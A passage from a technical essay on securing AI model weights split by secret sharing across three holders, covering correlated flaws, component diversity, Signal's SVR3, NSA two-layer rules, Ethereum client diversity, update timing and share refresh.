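In the first row, all three stacks are open at the same time for about four hours a year. With ten times as many flaws, they are open together for 64 days, more than 300 times as long. Repairing flaws ten times faster exactly cancels this increase, because the result depends only on the product of λ and w. The last row is plausible, given that Supermicro took a year to fix its BMC signature check properly.

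The first row understates the risk for two reasons. One is that a thief can collect the shares one at a time until the holders refresh them. If the holders keep the same shares for a year, each stack has a 66 percent chance of being open at some point, and there is a 29 percent chance that all three will be.

The other complication is that the holders may have some flaws in common. Suppose a single flaw opens all three stacks only once every ten years, and the repairs again take 30 days. Such flaws alone would leave all three open 0.8 percent of the time, 16 times as long as their separate flaws do.

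### How AI-assisted flaw discovery changes the calculation

AI can make λ rise suddenly without any change in the software. For example, Moore used language models to find flaws that had been in BMC firmware all along. An attacker who runs a similar search privately gets new ways in without the holders knowing.

Over time, the same tools could reduce λ. Old code contains a limited number of flaws, and if makers find and fix them faster than new code adds more, attackers will have fewer to use. This works only for products that somebody still maintains, so λ may rise for a holder with an old server board while it falls for newer boards.

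The effect on w is also mixed. When a maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new files to find the flaw, and language models speed up this comparison. The window may therefore open within hours for holders that have not yet installed the fix. AI also helps makers write and test repairs, but a holder may still have to wait for its server's maker to sign new firmware, and then take the server out of service. If makers or holders find and repair a flaw before any attacker can use it, the window never opens.

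AI may also make the windows overlap, which the cubed formula ignores. Anyone with access to a new, more capable model can use it to search every holder's software for flaws on the same day. Suppose each of three stacks has one usable flaw a year, but a new model reveals all three flaws at once. If the repairs take 30 days, all three stacks are open together for 8.2 percent of the year instead of the 0.05 percent the formula gives. This could happen even if the stacks share no code and have different kinds of flaws, because the flaws all become discoverable on the same date.

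### Flaws that operating systems have in common

Records of known flaws provide some evidence about real products. In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2011), Garcia, Bessani and colleagues used about 15 years of entries in the US National Vulnerability Database to count how many flaws affected more than one of 11 operating systems.

Many pairs of operating systems had few flaws in common, particularly pairs from different families, such as a Windows system and OpenBSD. Two versions of Windows shared many more. The overlap shrank when the researchers left out flaws in bundled applications and flaws that an attacker could use only from the machine itself. This benefits a holder that removes unneeded programs and lets nobody else log in. A later study by the group extended the records to 18 years and again found combinations with little overlap.

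These counts probably miss some common flaws. A database entry lists only the products that someone has reported as affected, and nobody may have checked the others. Closely related flaws in two systems can also have separate entries. *Lazarus* (Garcia, Bessani and Neves, 2019), a system that automatically chooses combinations of operating systems, therefore also groups entries with similar descriptions.

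Even an accurate count of shared flaws would be hard to convert into a probability that the holders are compromised together. If two systems had 200 flaws each and only one in common, an attacker who knew that one could still compromise both. The studies also covered only one layer of the server, and the holders may use the same components in other layers.

### Program versions written by language models

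Language models have made it much cheaper to produce extra versions of a program, which could help an owner who needs two or three different MPC libraries. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether such versions fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI agents. They used 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and asked each model to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of those 48 failed together, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

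Most of the faulty programs failed on the same two conditions, which involved checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. Neither the programming language nor the agent system reliably prevented the mistake. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

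Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and had each group vote by majority. The groups failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single program. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version design with coding agents is useful. But much of the apparent gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

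Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. Among programs that passed three basic tests, a single program solved a problem completely 88 percent of the time, and five programs voting together did so 91 percent of the time. This gain was only 44 percent of what independent failures would have given. With five programs from the same model, that share fell to 24 percent. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request made much less difference than changing the model.

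The programs failed together even more often on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. This is worrying for security because attackers deliberately try extreme and malformed inputs, like the oversized messages that MP-SPDZ once accepted.

Neither experiment tested the strongest models now available or looked for security flaws. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may still coincide. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, the stronger models had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

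An owner who has AI models review the holders' code must also estimate how often the reviewers miss the same flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that models from different companies may have learned from much of the same public text, so using different companies' models does not make their errors independent. It proposes measuring the overlap by testing the models on a set of known flaws. If two models each miss 10 percent of the flaws and their errors are independent, both will miss the same 1 percent. If both miss the same 5 percent instead, their coincident-failure ratio is 5, and the second model catches only half of the flaws the first missed, rather than 90 percent.

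### Why none of these numbers is a measured risk of theft

The values of q, β and λ in these examples are assumptions chosen to show how the formulas behave. The experiments measured how often programs gave wrong answers to test inputs, and most wrong answers would not let anyone read a share. The operating system studies counted published flaws, which include many that nobody used and exclude those that attackers kept secret.

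Nobody has published a record of attacks on secret-shared weights from which to calculate a rate, and building one would take impractically long. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a safety system must respond correctly about 4,600 times in a row before its users can be 99 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 times. By the same arithmetic, showing that the yearly risk of theft is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 4,600 years of operation without a theft, totaled across similar arrangements. Three arrangements that ran for ten years without a theft would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the yearly risk was below about 10 percent. Even that assumes the owners would have noticed a theft and attackers did not improve in the meantime.

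An owner can still use the formulas to compare designs by entering a low and a high guess for each number and checking whether the same design comes out better. Suppose an attacker currently needs the shares of all three holders. The owner can afford either to add two holders, so that an attacker would need all five shares, or to replace enough common components to halve β. With q = 0.05, halving β reduces the risk more whenever β is above about 0.005. An owner who believes β is between 0.02 and 0.5 can therefore choose the new components without a better estimate.

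## Choosing different components for different share holders

An owner who replaces common components should put different implementations at different share holders. A second implementation that handles the same share at the same site only gives an attacker another way in.

Suppose a holder keeps its share on servers from two makers, and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of breaking into each kind in a given year. Breaking into either kind is enough to steal the share, so the chance of theft rises from 5 to 9.75 percent. If the owner instead gives the two kinds of server to two different holders, and an attacker needs both shares, the chance of the attacker getting both is 0.25 percent if the flaws are independent.

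### Where each component should go

A share holder is safer keeping spare servers of the kind it already uses than buying a second kind. Companies often buy from two suppliers so that a shortage or a recall does not stop their work, but a share holder that does this ends up with two kinds of server that can each read its share. Using only one kind means accepting that a recall may interrupt the service.

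Only one share holder should use a given manufacturer's products. Suppose holder A has an Nvidia GPU and an AMD processor, while holder B has an AMD GPU and an Intel processor. A thief who steals AMD's signing keys might then get into both. If A and B swap processors, the thief could use those keys only against B. B now depends entirely on AMD, but this adds little risk, because a flaw in either of its chips could already have exposed its share.

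Many layers have only two good suppliers, so two of the three holders have to use the same product. The owner can still choose which holder gets the different one in each layer. Suppose an attacker needs all three shares, and there are three such layers whose products all come from separate makers. If holders A and B use the same product in every layer and C uses the other, compromising any of the three components at A and B together with any of C's three exposes all the shares, which makes nine two-component cut sets. If C has the different product in the first layer, A in the second and B in the third, there are only six. With equally reliable components, the second layout reduces the risk from such pairs by about a third.

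### Signal's SVR3

The messaging service Signal built the best-documented system of this kind, SVR3, which lets users who have lost their phones recover a secret key with a PIN. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang et al., 2024) describes how SVR3 splits the protection of each key across three types of trusted execution environment (TEE) on three clouds: Intel SGX on Microsoft Azure, AMD SEV-SNP on Google Cloud, and Nitro on Amazon's AWS. The threshold is three out of three, so the key stays safe even if an attacker compromises two of them.

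The SVR3 servers cost $0.0025 per user per year, or $1.25 million a year for 500 million users, and recovering a key takes 365 milliseconds. Running a model on shares would cost far more, because each SVR3 server handles only a tiny secret and the three clouds never have to exchange messages with each other. The holders of a model may exchange more than a thousand rounds of messages for one answer.

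Signal gave up some availability for this protection, because users can recover a key only while all three clouds are working. In its notes on the code, Signal says it would rather discard every secret than leak one. It can accept that loss because a user's phone normally still has the key and can back it up again. An owner of model weights can accept the same loss only if they keep a complete copy offline, which then needs its own protection.

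SVR3 uses different hardware and a different cloud for each of its three servers, but Signal administers all three and runs the same codebase on them. Even though phones check each server's attestation, a bug in that code could still compromise all three.

Signal's software first supported the AMD servers on Azure, where the design places the Intel servers. Signal then corrected this by moving AMD support to Google Cloud. Without that move, someone who controlled Azure could have attacked two of the three TEEs.

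The design assumes that an attacker is unlikely to compromise all three TEEs simultaneously. Connell and colleagues first defined "simultaneously" as within the time Signal needs to learn of a flaw and replace the affected TEEs. That period is too short, because a thief who copied a share before the repair still has it afterwards. In the longer version of the paper, they instead treat compromises as simultaneous if they all happen between two changes of the user's key. An owner of weights needs this second definition, with the period ending when the holders refresh their shares.

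TEE.fail, the 2025 attack that uses a device on the memory bus, weakens the assumption that TEEs from different makers fail independently. The same technique worked against both Intel and AMD TEEs, so an attacker who had prepared it for Azure could reuse much of the work at Google. The attacker would still need physical access at both companies and some other way into Nitro, which TEE.fail did not target. SVR3 therefore had, in effect, two separate technical barriers against this attacker instead of three.

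The attacker might not need to visit Azure. If phones accept every genuine Intel processor, an attacker could use an attestation key from any Intel server to impersonate the Intel part of SVR3. A Signal employee who controlled where phones connect would be well placed to try this.

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models, but Schneier (2025) replies in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the purpose of enclaves is to resist them. Signal had planned for physical attacks. Connell and colleagues list a cloud company with physical access among their attackers, and they expected some attacks to defeat one type of TEE. They relied on the other types to remain secure, which is reasonable only if those types have different weaknesses.

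Signal seems to have withdrawn SVR3 since then. A first version had reached millions of users by July 2024, and Signal's *Releases* record support for the production servers that year. On 31 January 2025, Signal removed a "deprecated" field for SVR3 logins from its server code. Library updates later in 2025 mention new servers for SVR2, the predecessor that uses only Intel SGX, and a newer service called SVR-B, but not SVR3. The code changes do not include Signal's reasons. SVR3 shows that a small team can build such a system at low cost, but it is no longer good evidence that an operator will keep one running.

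### The NSA's two-layer rule

The US National Security Agency's (NSA's) Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) programme lets government departments protect classified data with commercial products. NSA's *CSfC Customer Handbook* describes two nested, independent encryption tunnels for data that crosses an untrusted network, and two independent layers of encryption for stored data. NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified* (2017) explains that using two layers makes a single vulnerability less likely to reveal the data.

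This is consistent with the placement rule, even though it puts two products at one site. The second product handles only data that the first has already encrypted, so an attacker has to defeat both. By contrast, if two servers each hold a readable share, the attacker can choose which one to attack.

A share holder can use nested encryption for its disks and network connections. This doesn't protect the share while the model is running, because the MPC program needs the share unencrypted. The NSA's storage layers likewise protect a device only while it is off or before a user has logged in.

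The NSA normally accepts two layers as independent if they come from different manufacturers. One manufacturer can supply both, but NSA's *CSfC Components List* then requires it to document how the two products compare in four respects:

- the cryptographic hardware
- the code base, including the operating system
- the cryptographic libraries
- the development teams

The two code bases must be "significantly different", and the maker must show that its supply chain is no riskier than two separate vendors'. The NSA reviews the evidence for each pair. It has approved Samsung's phone encryption paired with Samsung's separate file encryption, and a hardware layer paired with a software layer in the same Curtiss-Wright storage device. A 2020 version of the NSA's *Components List* also lists approvals for Cisco.

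Products from different manufacturers can share firmware. Lenovo and Asus, for example, both shipped management controllers with the same flawed AMI firmware. An owner should therefore ask the NSA's four questions about every pair of products, including pairs from different companies.

AI developers are starting to adopt the two-layer rule. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for protecting frontier models against the most capable governments. It requires every connection between facilities to have at least two network encryptors, one behind the other, again from different manufacturers. For other hardware, it calls for several suppliers where feasible and other safeguards where the market offers too few.

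The draft repeats a warning from the US standards agency NIST that variety adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorized configurations. It also expresses uncertainty about whether even several encryptors in a row can secure a long-distance connection against a government.

Another part of the draft could rule out MPC between distant sites. It confines every system with direct access to the weights to an isolated network called a Weight Enclave, and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. An owner following the standard would have to decide whether a server with a single share has direct access. If it does, share holders at different sites could not exchange the messages that MPC needs.

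### Three holders with Nvidia, AMD and Google chips

Suppose an owner wants three holders and can get accelerators from Nvidia, AMD and Google. An attacker needs all three shares. A first plan could look like this:

| Layer | Holder A | Holder B | Holder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Nvidia GPU | AMD GPU | Google TPU |
| Processor | Intel | AMD | Google's choice |
| BMC | Aspeed chip with AMI firmware | Nuvoton chip with OpenBMC | Google's choice |
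| Hypervisor | None, on the holder's own machine | None, on the holder's own machine | Google's version of KVM |
| Operator | A's staff | B's staff | Google |
| MPC library | Library 1 | Library 1, adapted for AMD | Library 2 |

B's two main chips both come from AMD, which follows the placement rule. It may be hard to find an AMD GPU server with a Nuvoton controller. If so, A and B can both use Aspeed's controller, provided Google confirms that C does not. C's TPUs normally have to be rented from Google, so the owner must ask Google about the remaining entries and treat any it won't disclose as shared.

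### Why unlike chips can compute on shares together

AI models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. If a chip keeps three digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so they often get slightly different results.

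An ordinary model can tolerate these differences, but a calculation on shares can't. In the 64-bit system described earlier, a weight of 1.5 is encoded as 98,304, and each of its shares is a random number that can exceed 10 billion billion. Storing such a share in 32-bit floating point could change it by up to 550 billion. When the holders added their shares together, an error that large would be several million times the encoded weight.

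MPC programs avoid the problem by calculating with whole numbers modulo 2^64. This involves no rounding, so correct programs on an Nvidia GPU, an AMD GPU and a TPU get exactly the same result, whatever order they add the numbers in.

The fast circuits in AI chips can multiply only small numbers, often of 8 bits, so the program has to cut each 64-bit number into pieces. The same trick works in decimal with 47 × 36 modulo 100:

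- 7 × 6 = 42
- 4 × 6 = 24, which stands for 240
- 7 × 3 = 21, which stands for 210

These add up to 492, or 92 modulo 100. The fourth product, 4 × 3, stands for 1,200 and can't affect the last two digits, so the program skips it. With eight pieces per number, one 64-bit multiplication takes 36 small ones. If a chip's fast circuits accept only floating-point numbers, the programmer must also keep the pieces and sums small enough that the chip never rounds.

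### What programmers have to rewrite

Much existing MPC code for GPUs, including FuseFSS, uses Nvidia's CUDA. Moving it to the other two chips involves at least four kinds of work:

- Matrix multiplication needs a new version for each chip, because the sizes of the pieces and the fast circuits differ.
- Comparisons and other non-linear steps use operations on single bits and often a cryptographic generator. AI chips are less suited to these than to multiplying matrices.
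- Holders that expand the same seed into random numbers must get identical output, down to the last bit.
- All holders must follow the same rule for scaling results back. Multiplying 1.5 by 2, for example, means multiplying 98,304 by 131,072, and the holders then have to divide their shares by 65,536 to get a result that stands for 3.

The three versions are easier to test than ordinary AI software. The owner can run made-up weights and fixed random numbers through all three and compare each holder's output with that of a slow, simple program on an ordinary processor. The arithmetic in these steps is exact, so any difference is a bug. The tests should include the largest possible values, where an overlooked rounding error is most likely to appear.

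AMD provides tools that translate much CUDA code automatically, but the translated program keeps the original's logical mistakes. In the plan above, A and B therefore use the same library even though they use different chips. The two versions would fail the NSA's test because their code bases are not significantly different. C's separately written library prevents a bug in Library 1 alone from compromising all three holders, unless the bug lets a dishonest holder learn the others' secrets from their messages.

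### The slowest holder sets the pace

In each round, the holders wait for the last message before they continue. Suppose a model needs 1,100 rounds, and the calculation in each takes 10 milliseconds at A and B but 25 at C. The calculations then take 27.5 seconds in total, and faster GPUs at A and B would not reduce this. If C were as fast as the others, the total would be 11 seconds.

A can't take over any of C's work, because it would need C's share. The owner can add TPUs at C, which speeds up large matrix operations but helps less with the many small steps between them. If each holder is also occasionally slow for its own reasons, more rounds will be late, because a delay at any one holder delays the whole round.

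An owner should therefore measure the speed of the complete program on all three chips before signing contracts with the holders. Published speeds for ordinary AI work are a poor guide because they rarely cover 64-bit integer arithmetic.

### Parts that remain common

Even this varied plan leaves several components in common.

| Common part | Holders | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| MPC protocol | All three | Have specialists prove the security of the exact version in use |
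| Linux kernel | Probably all three | Put a gateway with a different operating system in front of each holder, and let nobody else run programs on the servers |
| Library 1 | A and B | Keep C's library separate |
| Type of memory encryption | A and B, and perhaps C | Use separate sites and accept only listed processors |
| Caliptra, the open design for checking firmware | Possibly all three | Ask AMD, Google and Nvidia which of their chips contain it |
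| Memory makers and chip factory | Probably all three | Record them, and give them less weight than common software |
| The owner's splitting machine, key server and release system | All three | Require each holder's approval for new code, and keep the splitting machine offline |

The Linux kernel deserves the most attention because it is easy to overlook in a table of chips and brands. A kernel flaw that can be exploited over the network might let an attacker into all three holders' servers at once. Nvidia also supports Windows, so A could run that instead, but its programmers would have to adapt the software again, and the owner would have to check that the GPU's confidential computing still works. Using gateways from three different makers is cheaper, but it helps only against attacks that a gateway can block.

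If A replaced its Intel processor with Nvidia's Grace to reduce its number of suppliers, it could also end up with the same processor core as C, because Google's Axion processor uses the same Arm core as Grace.

### Whether variety lets in weaker products

If one stack is the best available, giving it to only one holder means that the others get something worse. Suppose an attacker's chance of breaking the best stack in a year is 0.02, and the chances for the next two are 0.05 and 0.10. If the three are independent, the results are as follows:

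| Arrangement | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Three different stacks, all three shares needed | 0.0001 |
| Three different stacks, any two shares needed | 0.0078 |
| The best stack at every holder | 0.02 |
| One especially secure stack at every holder | 0.005 |

The first figure is the chance that all three stacks are compromised, 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10. The second is the sum of that chance and the chances that exactly two are compromised (0.0009, 0.0019 and 0.0049). With a common stack, the attacker can use the same flaw on every server, so the threshold makes no difference.

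Using three different stacks is much safer than using the ordinary common stack, even though the third product is weak. But a common stack with a risk of 0.005 is safer than three different ones if any two shares are enough to reconstruct the weights. An owner might reach that risk by spending the whole budget on one small, well-tested stack and formally verifying its most sensitive parts. If all three shares are needed, the common stack would need a risk below 0.0001 to be safer, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that.

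The owner may have two good stacks and have to choose between a weak third one and a second copy of the best. If any two shares are enough, copying the best stack gives a risk of 0.02, because one flaw then exposes two shares. The weak third stack is better as long as the attacker's chance of breaking it is below about 28 percent. If all three shares are necessary, a second copy gives a risk of 0.001. The weak third stack would be no worse than that even if every attacker could break it, and it would be better if it offered any protection.

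These comparisons assume that the stacks are compromised independently, which the Knight–Leveson experiment gives good reason to doubt. Suppose a flaw in something all three holders use, such as the protocol, adds a 0.005 chance that all three are compromised. When all three shares are needed, the risk then rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0051, slightly higher than with the especially secure common stack. Replacing the weakest stack with one half as likely to be compromised would lower this by only 0.00005. The owner should therefore address the parts all three have in common before looking for a better third product.

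A weak holder also makes break-ins more frequent, and an intruder who controls it can send malformed messages to the other two. The chance that at least one of the three stacks is compromised in a given year is 16 percent, compared with 2 percent for the best stack alone. Most of these break-ins would not expose the weights, but the owner has to detect and respond to each one.

The NSA limits the problem by setting a minimum standard before it considers variety. A product must pass a laboratory evaluation, and its maker must agree to fix flaws promptly. The agency also looks at the maker's record of fixing them. An owner can apply the same test and exclude any product whose maker no longer fixes its flaws, even if two holders must then use the same product.

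### Ethereum's client software

Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, has run for years on different programs that follow one specification. Operators called validators put down a deposit and vote on blocks of transactions, using client software from any of several independent teams. A block becomes final when validators with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it. If a client used by more than a third of validators stops working, the network can't finalize anything until enough validators return. If a client used by more than two-thirds accepts an invalid block, the network may finalize that block.

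On 4 December 2025, a few hours after a network upgrade, a bug caused the client Prysm to use up its computing capacity reconstructing an earlier state of the network to check votes that referred to it. Prysm's developers reported that the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks over about four and a half hours, and that participation in voting fell as low as 75 percent. The other clients did not have the bug, so participation stayed above the two-thirds needed to finalize blocks. The same bug in Lighthouse, a client that was running on just over half of the nodes at the time, would probably have stopped finalization.

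Variety kept Ethereum available because the network can run without a quarter of its validators, but a typical MPC arrangement needs all three of its holders. Even if two shares are enough to reconstruct the weights, the classic protocol for Shamir shares needs all three holders to take part in multiplying shared values. Suppose each stack independently has a 2 percent chance per month of a bug that stops it. The service would then stop in 2 percent of months if all three holders ran the same stack, and in 5.9 percent if each ran a different one. An owner who chooses different components to protect the weights should therefore expect more outages and plan for them.

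Ethereum's history also shows that operators who choose for themselves often settle on the same program. Prysm ran on about two-thirds of the nodes in early 2022. Its share fell after other developers and users campaigned for variety, but Lighthouse then grew to more than half. Among the separate programs that execute transactions, Geth still had around 80 percent at the start of 2024. The most popular program is often the sensible choice for a single operator, because it has the most users to ask for help and a long record of working, and because much of the risk from a common bug falls on everyone else.

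Ethereum uses financial penalties to discourage validators from converging on one client. If many validators break certain rules at about the same time, each loses more of its deposit than it would for the same offence alone, so a popular client is a riskier choice. The penalties have not prevented one client from gaining a majority.

Share holders face similar temptations. B may find it easier to hire engineers for Nvidia's GPUs than for AMD's, and C may want to replace its own library with the one that A and B already know how to run. Each change would look reasonable to the holder making it. The owner has an advantage over Ethereum because it deals with only three operators and can assign their components by contract. The contract should name the product in each layer, require the owner's consent before a holder replaces one, and require the owner to cover the extra cost of running a less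 popular product.

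## Updating servers, refreshing shares and responding to a shared flaw

Share holders have to keep updating their servers, and the timing of each update involves a trade-off. If all three holders install a new version at once, a flaw planted in it reaches every server on the same day. If they install it one after another, the last holder's server keeps the old version's flaws for weeks after attackers have learned about them.

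### Urgent fixes and routine releases

Waiting before installing new versions of public software packages protects against most planted flaws, because somebody usually finds them quickly. In September 2025 an attacker tricked one maintainer into revealing a login, then published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other JavaScript packages. These packages are downloaded more than 2 billion times a week, but the malicious versions were available for only about two hours. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 such incidents and concludes that a short delay could have kept out most of the short-lived malicious versions. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) describes a separate review by William Woodruff, in which eight of ten attacks had a window of less than a week.

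Waiting to update is dangerous if the new version fixes a flaw that attackers can use. The average time from the release of a patch to the first attack on the flaw was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Google research reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that the attacks began before the patch was out. These averages cover only flaws that attackers used, so they are a poor guide to the typical flaw, but a holder can't tell in advance whether attackers will use a particular flaw.

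The usual answer is to treat routine updates and security fixes differently. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates to software projects, now waits three days before proposing a routine release but proposes security fixes immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that CISA has shortened its deadline for the most serious flaws to three days, partly because attackers use AI. Federal agencies must fix the vulnerable system, disable it or take it off the internet. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the strictest deadline covers internet-facing systems with flaws that attackers are already exploiting and can either exploit automatically or use to take full control. The new deadlines take effect on 7 December 2026.

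The threshold determines how much of the conflict remains. Suppose all three holders, A, B and C, run the same driver, someone announces a flaw in it, and the fixed version might contain a planted flaw. If an attacker needs all three shares, A can install the fix at once while B and C wait a few days. The old flaw then exposes only B and C, and a planted flaw would expose only A, so an attacker would need both flaws. If any two shares are enough, staggering the fix doesn't help, because at least two of the three holders will be running the same version and a flaw in that version exposes enough shares. The owner should then normally have every holder install the fix, because the old flaw is known to exist and the planted one is only possible. If the owner can accept an outage, the holders can instead disconnect until someone has reviewed the fix.

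| Kind of update | When to install it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fix for a flaw that attackers are using or could easily use | Within three days, at one holder first if all three shares are needed and otherwise at all of them; disconnect if there is no fix yet | A planted or faulty fix reaches several holders before anyone has studied it |
| Fix for a flaw that is hard to reach, such as one behind a closed management network | Within two weeks, one holder at a time | An attacker combines it with a second flaw |
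| Routine release | After 7 days at the first holder, 21 at the second and 42 at the third | The release silently fixed a flaw that the last holder still has |
| Change to the messages between holders | On the same day everywhere, after a test with made-up weights | A planted flaw reaches every holder at once |

The 42-day delay is a compromise that would have kept the XZ backdoor from reaching the third holder, but not the SolarWinds one. Each holder also needs a fixed date for installing a release, because without one a deliberate delay easily turns into neglect. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) distinguishes deliberate delays from neglected updates and cites earlier research linking outdated dependencies to greater security risk.

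Some updates require a restart, which erases a server's memory. Signal kept its users' secrets only in memory. For urgent processor updates, Connell and colleagues therefore planned to add patched servers one by one, copy the data to them and then shut down the old ones. A share holder can do the same, but an attacker can steal the share from either server while both the old and new ones are running, so the holder should keep the overlap to hours. Signal's new software versions ran beside the old ones for about 90 days because users' phones had to move the data.

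### How a share refresh works

An update closes a flaw but doesn't take back a share that someone has already copied. To keep a copied share from being combined with later ones, the holders need a share refresh, which replaces every share with a new random one while leaving the weights unchanged. *How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) introduced the idea for attackers who move from one machine to another. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) turned it into a practical protocol for Shamir shares. In both, the holders add shares of zero to their own shares and delete the old ones.

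In the earlier example, A holds 3, B holds 9 and C holds 5 as shares of the weight 7, modulo 10. The refresh has four steps:

1. Each holder draws three random digits that add up to 0 modulo 10.
2. It keeps one digit and sends one to each of the other two holders over an encrypted connection.
3. Each holder adds the three digits it now has to its old share.
4. Each holder deletes its old share and all the digits.

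| | A | B | C | Total, last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits that A draws | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Digits that B draws | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Digits that C draws | 4 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Old share | 3 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| New share | 7 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

A thief who copied A's old 3 and later gets B's 4 and C's 6 will calculate 13, which is 3 modulo 10, instead of 7. With Shamir's method, each holder picks a random line that equals 0 at x = 0. The old shares 0, 4 and 8 modulo 11 lay on a line with slope 4. If the holders' lines add up to one with slope 2, adding that line to the old shares gives new shares of 2, 8 and 3, which lie on a line with slope 6 that still equals 7 at x = 0.

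The holders also have to refresh or replace any stored Beaver triples, because those can expose the weights too.

Herzberg and colleagues' protocol includes three further protections:

- **Checking the updates.** If B sent digits that added up to 1, the weight would silently change from 7 to 8. Each holder therefore publishes values that let the others check its numbers without learning them. The holders ignore contributions from a cheater and alert the administrators.
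- **Restoring a lost share.** If C loses its share, the others can rebuild it without showing C their own shares, provided that enough of them remain. This is impossible if every share is necessary.
- **Replacing the connection keys.** Each holder creates new keys and signs them with its old ones. An intruder who stole an old key can announce a false new one, but the holder will announce its own as well, and the two conflicting messages reveal the break-in.

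The checks were practical for a single cryptographic key, but they are slow for a whole model. A server doing 100,000 checks a second would need 116 days for a trillion weights. Testing large random combinations of weights would be much faster, but specialists would have to prove that version secure. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel found attacks on several published refresh schemes and had to modify them, so improvising a scheme would be risky. At the least, the holders should run the model on a known input with the new shares before they delete the old ones, because a faulty refresh could otherwise destroy the weights.

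Herzberg and colleagues assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the holders in any period. An owner who needs all three shares to rebuild the weights wants protection against two dishonest holders, which calls for a scheme that tolerates a dishonest majority. *Brief Announcement* (Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2016) describes one. Herzberg and colleagues' protocol also relies on a common clock. *APSS* (Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse) gives a version that doesn't, which makes it harder for an attacker to stop the refresh by delaying messages.

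### Deleting the old shares

Ostrovsky and Yung point out that protection against a moving attacker is impossible unless machines can erase their memory. Suppose a thief copied A's 3 and B's 9 before the refresh. If C keeps its old 5 on a backup drive, the thief can break into C a year later and recover the weight. Keeping the digits used in the refresh is just as bad, because anyone who has C's new share of 6 and knows that C added 1 can subtract to get the 5.

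A holder can't prove that it has no other copy of a share, but several measures make a forgotten copy less likely. The holder can encrypt each period's share with a new key, keep the key on a separate machine and destroy the key after the refresh. The encrypted share then becomes unreadable in backups, on worn-out drives and in the old data that solid-state drives often keep after a program overwrites it. An attestation can show that the approved program carried out the deletion, but not that nobody copied the share first, so the owner should also inspect backup settings and the records of destroyed drives.

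### What a refresh costs for a trillion weights

For a model with a trillion weights, sending one 8-terabyte share takes about 11 minutes at 100 gigabits per second. In the protocol above, each of the three holders sends 8 terabytes to each of the other two, which takes about 21 minutes over one such connection, or 3.6 hours at 10 gigabits per second. The holders can keep serving users during the transfer, but they must all switch to the new shares at the same moment, because mixing old and new shares gives meaningless results.

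A bigger problem is that a refresh can hide the theft of a share. Each holder sends out random-looking data exactly as large as a share, so a gateway can't tell whether an implant has sent the real share instead.

The holders can avoid these transfers by exchanging seeds. Each pair agrees on a random 32-byte seed and uses the same generator to expand it into a trillion numbers. One holder adds these numbers to its shares, and the other subtracts them, so the total stays the same. In the toy example, suppose the seed of A and B gives 6, that of B and C gives 8, and that of A and C gives 5:

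- A adds 6 and subtracts 5, so its share goes from 3 to 4.
- B adds 8 and subtracts 6, so its share goes from 9 to 1.
- C adds 5 and subtracts 8, so its share goes from 5 to 2.

The new shares still add up to 7. Each holder has to generate 16 terabytes of random numbers, which takes about four minutes if 32 processor cores each produce 2 gigabytes a second. Reading and rewriting the share on disk may take longer. The strict limit on outgoing data can stay in place throughout.

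| | Sending full random numbers | Exchanging seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Data that each holder sends | 16 terabytes | A few hundred bytes |
| Main work | About 21 minutes of transfer at 100 gigabits per second | Generating 16 terabytes of random numbers |
| Protection depends on | The random source, the encrypted connections and deletion | The same, and a generator that nobody can predict without the seed |
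| What brings a stolen old share up to date | 8 terabytes of updates | Two seeds, or 64 bytes |

The last row shows why the seeds need as much protection as the shares. A thief who has A's old share, 3, and learns both of A's seeds can add 6 and subtract 5 to get the new share without returning to A. The thief can also get the seeds from B and C, which each hold one. If B and C keep their seeds, this thief can break into both after the refresh, take their new shares and calculate A's, so the refresh would have achieved nothing.

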